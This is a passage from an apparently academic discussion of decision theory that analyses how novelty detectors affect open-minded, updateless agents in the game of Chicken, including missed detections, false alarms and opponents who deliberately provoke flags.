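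The direct use of a novelty detector is therefore to start a search for hypotheses, delay an irreversible step or prompt a request for advice from someone who may already know about crazy predictors. The agent can do any of these and remain updateless, because the original policy can include them. The agent that Halpern and colleagues describe cannot predict what would make her abandon her view of the world. She could still plan to pause if her detector raises a flag, but she cannot plan how to respond to the particular hypothesis that the search produces.

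Delay is valuable because an open-minded agent can choose only among policies that are still available. A driver who has thrown her steering wheel out of the window, the classic way to win at Chicken, cannot swerve whatever she realizes later. The best time to raise a flag is before an irreversible step like this. But pausing to think can itself amount to a choice. If Alice keeps driving straight while she thinks, she is daring, just as the Uber car kept moving during its one-second delay in braking. A policy that prescribes a search must therefore also specify what the agent does during the search.

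### Missed novelties, false alarms and provoked flags

When a detector misses a novelty, an open-minded agent behaves like a closed-minded one. Suppose Alice would have sufficient reason to swerve if she thought of crazy predictors, but she searches for new explanations only when her detector raises a flag. If it flags 40% of crazy predictors and she always finds the right explanation in time, her average payoff against them is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−10) = −6.4. Her average payoff would be −1 with a perfect detector and −10 with no detector.

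A false alarm wastes an agent's time and effort on a search, and the break-even calculation for a single flag shows when a search is worth that risk. If she has made a commitment and suspends it during every search, other people can also take advantage of the interruption, even if nobody meant to cause it.

They may also cause it deliberately. Halpern and Piermont model people who decide strategically whether to make someone else aware of something, and *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) describes how discoveries during play can change the players' understanding of the game. In the Chicken example, the normal predictor gains by drawing attention to a real possibility. Against an agent that relies on a detector, an opponent need only do something strange enough to trigger a flag.

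Suppose that 5% of predictors are crazy and that Alice swerves whenever her detector raises a flag. Normal predictors learn to trigger the detector and then dare, so she gets −1 every time. If she ignored every flag, she would average −0.5. The detector doubles her losses even though it makes no technical errors, since the behaviour it flags really is unusual.

Macé and colleagues' defence of accepting exploitation does not cover this case. Their open-minded Alice changes her policy because she has discovered something she would have wanted to consider from the start. A provoked flag may occur without any such discovery, and she would then have no reason to endorse the change.

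Alice can protect herself by keeping her commitment until the search produces a hypothesis, and then giving that hypothesis the probability it should have had at the start. A strange manoeuvre may remind her that crazy drivers exist, but it doesn't make them more common. If the correct probability is 5%, she keeps daring, and a normal predictor who foresees this has no reason to provoke her. He can still gain if the correct probability is above 10%, or if he can make her overestimate it, which may be easy just after she has met someone who seems crazy.

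The drawback of this protection is that Alice may crash into a real crazy predictor while she is still searching. Whether to suspend a commitment at the first flag should therefore depend partly on who could have caused the flag. A car that detects possible floodwater can safely stop by default if the road behind it is clear, because no opponent benefits from a false alarm. A negotiator whose opponent benefits from every pause has more reason to keep the commitment in force during the search, unless the next step could cause a severe, irreversible loss.
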